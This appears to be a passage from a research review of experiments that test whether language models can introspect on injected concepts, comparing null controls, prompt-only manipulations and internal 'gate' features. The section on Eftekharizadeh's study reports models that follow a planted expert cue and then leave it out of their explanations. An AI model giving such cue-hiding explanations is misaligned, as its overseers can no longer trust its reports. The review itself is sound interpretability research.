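The control trials in Lindsey's test are an under-matched null because they contain neither an injection nor anything else unusual. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that this makes the test ambiguous. On every trial, the statements "someone changed my activations" and "my state is unusual" are either both true or both false, so a model that detects only unusual states would score as well as one that detects changes to its activations.

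Singh and colleagues' alternative pushes the model towards a concept through text alone. The prompt opens with lines such as "You are obsessed with X" and "Think about X constantly", where X is one of 32 concepts, and then continues with the usual explanation and question. They ran these prompt-only trials alongside injected and untouched ones. For each model, they searched for the layer and strength that gave the best detection of injections, then reran that setting with more samples.

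In the first version of the test, the model could answer only that a thought was injected or that none was. The table shows how often three of the models answered "injected".

| Model | Untouched | Injected | Prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma made no false reports on the untouched trials, but it was more than four times as likely to report an injection after a pushy prompt as after a real injection. If those were the only two possibilities, its report would be evidence against an injection. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B came closest to reproducing Lindsey's results, with few false reports on untouched trials, but they also often reported injections on the prompt-only trials.

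The prompts may overstate the problem, however. They include the instruction "You must find a way to bring up X in every response", and the model is asked for a concept only if it reports an injection, so claiming one is the easiest way to obey. Lindsey worried about a similar incentive on injected trials, where the vector itself might push the model to mention the word, and tried a version that let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of injections in 50 trials. Adding the same option to the prompt-only trials would help separate obedience from false detection.

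The comparison also depends on how strong each manipulation is. In Macar and colleagues' study, the same Gemma model detected far more injections, about 39%, when they were made at layer 37, a layer that Singh and colleagues did not search. The two studies used different concepts and prompts, so their rates are not directly comparable. Still, injected and prompt-only trials could rank differently at another layer or with a milder prompt.

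In the second version of the test, Singh and colleagues told the model about both manipulations and let it choose among three answers. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-70B with one of their two prompts.

| Trial | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injected" | Answered "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Prompt only | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

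Singh and colleagues count this as a failure because Llama attributed injected thoughts to the prompt almost as often as to an injection. With their other prompt, Llama performed near chance and favoured the answer "injected", while Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may detect only a general irregularity, but they do not claim to have shown that models can't introspect.

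The table still contains some evidence that Llama can tell the manipulations apart. It answered "injected" 2.3 times as often on injected trials as on prompt-only ones, a difference of 23 percentage points, which is much larger than chance variation among 32 concepts would produce. A general detector could also produce this difference if the injections disturbed the model more than the prompts did.

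The last row is harder to explain because the manipulation is visible in the prompt, which is full of lines about an obsession with sushi. Yet Llama identified it only 27.7% of the time, barely more often than it reported a manipulation on untouched trials. Some of its errors may therefore come from not following the task. A useful positive control would be to ask the model separately whether the prompt contained text meant to make it talk about something.

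Other experiments give mixed support to the idea of a general detector. In some trials, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a concept into Qwen but told it that they had retrained its weights. Qwen was about as accurate as when they described the change correctly, which suggests that it could not tell what kind of change they had made. Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's first reply in the standard prompt, "Ok", with an unrelated word such as "Bread", so that the model appeared to have blurted it out. However, neither of their models reported an injection on control trials that contained this oddity, so not every irregularity triggers a report.

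Singh and colleagues could not run their test on Opus 4.1, because only Anthropic can inject vectors into it. But Lindsey tested whether Claude models confuse an injected concept with text. Opus 4.1 could repeat a sentence correctly and also name a concept that Lindsey injected while it read the sentence. This is some evidence that the model distinguishes injected concepts from text, although the sentence was not written to imitate an injection.

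### Injected trials where the right answer is still no

Another possible explanation is that injections make a model more likely to say yes to any question. A tester can check this by injecting a concept and asking a question whose correct answer is no. Lindsey did this with unrelated questions and found no increase in yes answers. Lederman and Mahowald asked each of their models 20 such questions, with 750 injected trials per question. For most of the questions that the models had answered correctly without an injection, they said yes in less than 3% of injected trials. The main exception for Qwen was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", to which it said yes in 22.7% of injected trials. This may be connected with its tendency to mention apples.

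These questions are easy to pass because the models are so unlikely to answer yes to begin with. If an injection multiplied the odds of a yes by 125 on every question, a model that claims an injection 0.2% of the time without one would claim it 20% of the time with one. If the same model had a one-in-a-million chance of saying that humans can breathe underwater, the injection would raise that chance to about one in 8,000, and 750 trials would probably not produce a single yes.

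A better check is to compare how injection changes the odds of yes over no on different questions. According to Macar and colleagues, Victor Godet did this for Mistral-22B in 2025 and found that injections shifted its answer to "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" about as much as its answer to the question about injected thoughts. In their larger models, however, Lederman and Mahowald found that injection mostly left the odds unchanged or lowered them on unrelated questions. On the question about injections, injection in the middle layers raised the odds, often by a factor of 10 to 1,000, even on trials where the model went on to answer no.

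Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added questions that their model was unsure about. Injection changed the probability of a yes by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers and by up to 8 points on matters of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. On common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, it changed the probability by up to 25.8 points. The largest change on the question about injections was 39.1 points. But under several of their prompts, the probability changed more on the misconceptions than on the question about injections.

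Control questions can also match the original question in form. Lederman and Mahowald kept the format of the experiment, including the claim that half the trials were controls, but changed what the researcher claimed to be doing. At one layer and strength, Qwen reported in 29% of injected trials that it could feel hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It never agreed to the Trump claim without an injection. Qwen detected real injections 53.9% of the time on average at the same layer, so a tendency to accept strange claims could explain a good part of that rate, but not all of it.

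In their closest control, Lederman and Mahowald injected a concept into Qwen and asked it whether someone had injected a thought into a different model, whose conversation it was reading. At many layers, Qwen answered yes about as often as when the question was about itself. At some earlier layers it answered yes much less often, and they at first took this as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state. They later found that the prompt about the other model was also much longer than the prompt about Qwen. When they wrote an equally long prompt about Qwen itself, Qwen rarely answered yes at those layers either. With a short prompt about another model, false reports rose, although they often stayed below the rate for Qwen itself. Lederman and Mahowald withdrew their original interpretation. The longer prompt had been an under-matched null, because it differed in length as well as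 in the model it asked about.

*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) describes a forced-choice test that gives the model two sentences and asks which has the stronger injected thought. A general push towards yes can't raise the model's score, and a model that detects nothing will be right half the time. The two sentences compete much as a target and a decoy do. Macar and colleagues report that Godet, too, found above-chance accuracy on a task without yes-or-no answers. However, a general detector of irregularities would also pass the two-sentence test, since only one of the sentences is strongly disturbed.

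### How the yes and the no arise inside the model

Macar and colleagues looked for the parts of Gemma3-27B that produce the answer. They found a group of features in its later layers, which they call *gates*, that promote the answer "no". The gates are most active when nobody has injected anything. Many more features in earlier layers, the *evidence carriers*, respond to injections in different directions and suppress the gates.

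The researchers tested this by switching features off or copying their values between trials. When they reset the most important gates to their values from trials without an injection, detection of injections fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from injected trials into trials without an injection, Gemma reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. These deliberately induced false reports show that the state of the gates alone can cause some of the answers. Switching off the 200 features that most directly promoted a yes made little difference.

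Macar and colleagues also tested whether detection could be explained by a single direction in the activations that pushes the model towards answering yes. If it could, a vector and its opposite could not both cause a yes. They took pairs of easily detected concepts, injected the difference between the two vectors, and then injected the opposite of that difference. In 23.3% of pairs, Gemma reported an injection both times.

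This is strong evidence against a simple push towards answering yes. It bears less on Singh and colleagues' objection, because a general detector of irregularities would also have many features that each respond to a different disturbance and together switch off a default answer of no. Both teams used Gemma-3-27B, so one direct test would be to run the prompt-only trials and record whether the text also suppresses the gates.

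The mechanism also helps explain the low rates of false reports. The base version of Gemma claimed an injection on 42.3% of untouched trials and about 40% of injected ones, so it could not tell them apart. In another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, false reports fell to almost zero only after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and the ability to detect injections appeared at the same stage. This training also teaches models to deny having inner states. When Macar and colleagues removed a direction associated with refusals from Gemma's activations, detection at a low injection strength rose almost sixfold, from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. If half the trials were injected, about one in ten of the altered model's reports would be false.

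### Scrambled labels and matched geometry

Researchers also use random vectors as nulls when testing whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave small language models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked why they had chosen it, the models seldom mentioned the expert.

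An explanation can use information without mentioning it, so Eftekharizadeh looked inside the models. The first step was to record how the activations changed when the cue named a different wrong option, and to fit a direction *v* for each such change. The second was to erase that direction from the activations left over from the answer,

*h* → *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*,

and measure how far the start of the explanation moved towards what it would have been with the other cue. On this scale, 1 is the effect of really changing the cue.

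In Llama-3.2-3B, the fitted directions reproduced about 95% of the variation between cues in questions that had played no part in the fitting. Erasing them had an effect of 0.0028, which is tiny but reliably above zero. Eftekharizadeh compared this with two kinds of null direction:

- A *covariance-matched* direction is random, but it is more likely to point where the model's activations vary most. It tests whether erasing any typical direction would have the same effect.
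- A *shuffled-label* direction comes from repeating the whole fitting procedure after scrambling which option each cue named. It tests whether the procedure would produce the effect without knowing which cue was which.

The shuffled-label directions reproduced 61–76% of the real directions' effect. Eftekharizadeh had decided in advance that a null should reproduce less than half, so the result failed this test. The covariance-matched directions had a clearly smaller effect than the real ones, so a researcher who ran only that control would have concluded that the explanation uses the cue.

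The shuffled-label null is stricter partly because it may be contaminated. Scrambling the labels does not scramble the activations, so the shuffled direction is still a combination of real changes that the cues caused. If the explanation draws on that part of the activations, erasing the shuffled direction will remove some of the information it uses. The 61–76% therefore shows that most of the effect does not depend on matching each direction to the right pair of options, but it is weaker evidence that the effect is unrelated to the cue. Eftekharizadeh is cautious because the scrambling also changes which pairs of options the fitting procedure compares.

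Both nulls could be adapted to concept injection. A covariance-matched vector would improve on norm-matched noise because it would point in directions that the model's activations normally take. To adapt the shuffled labels, a tester could apply Lindsey's method to random groups of words, subtracting one group's average activations from another's. The resulting vector would be made the same way as a concept vector but wouldn't represent any single word. If models detect disturbances regardless of content, as Lederman and Mahowald argue, they should report an injected thought about as often with these vectors as with concept vectors that cause an equal disturbance.

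Giving the vectors the same length does not make the disturbances equal. All of Eftekharizadeh's directions had length 1, but an edit removes more when more of the activations already lies along the direction. In Llama-3.2-3B, the shuffled-label edits were about as large as the real ones, so size does not explain why they had so much of the effect. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed the test against both nulls in a second experiment, which replaced the component along the direction instead of erasing it. But the real edits in that experiment were about three times as large as the shuffled-label ones and twelve times as large as the covariance-matched ones, which could explain the result even if the model did not use the cue.
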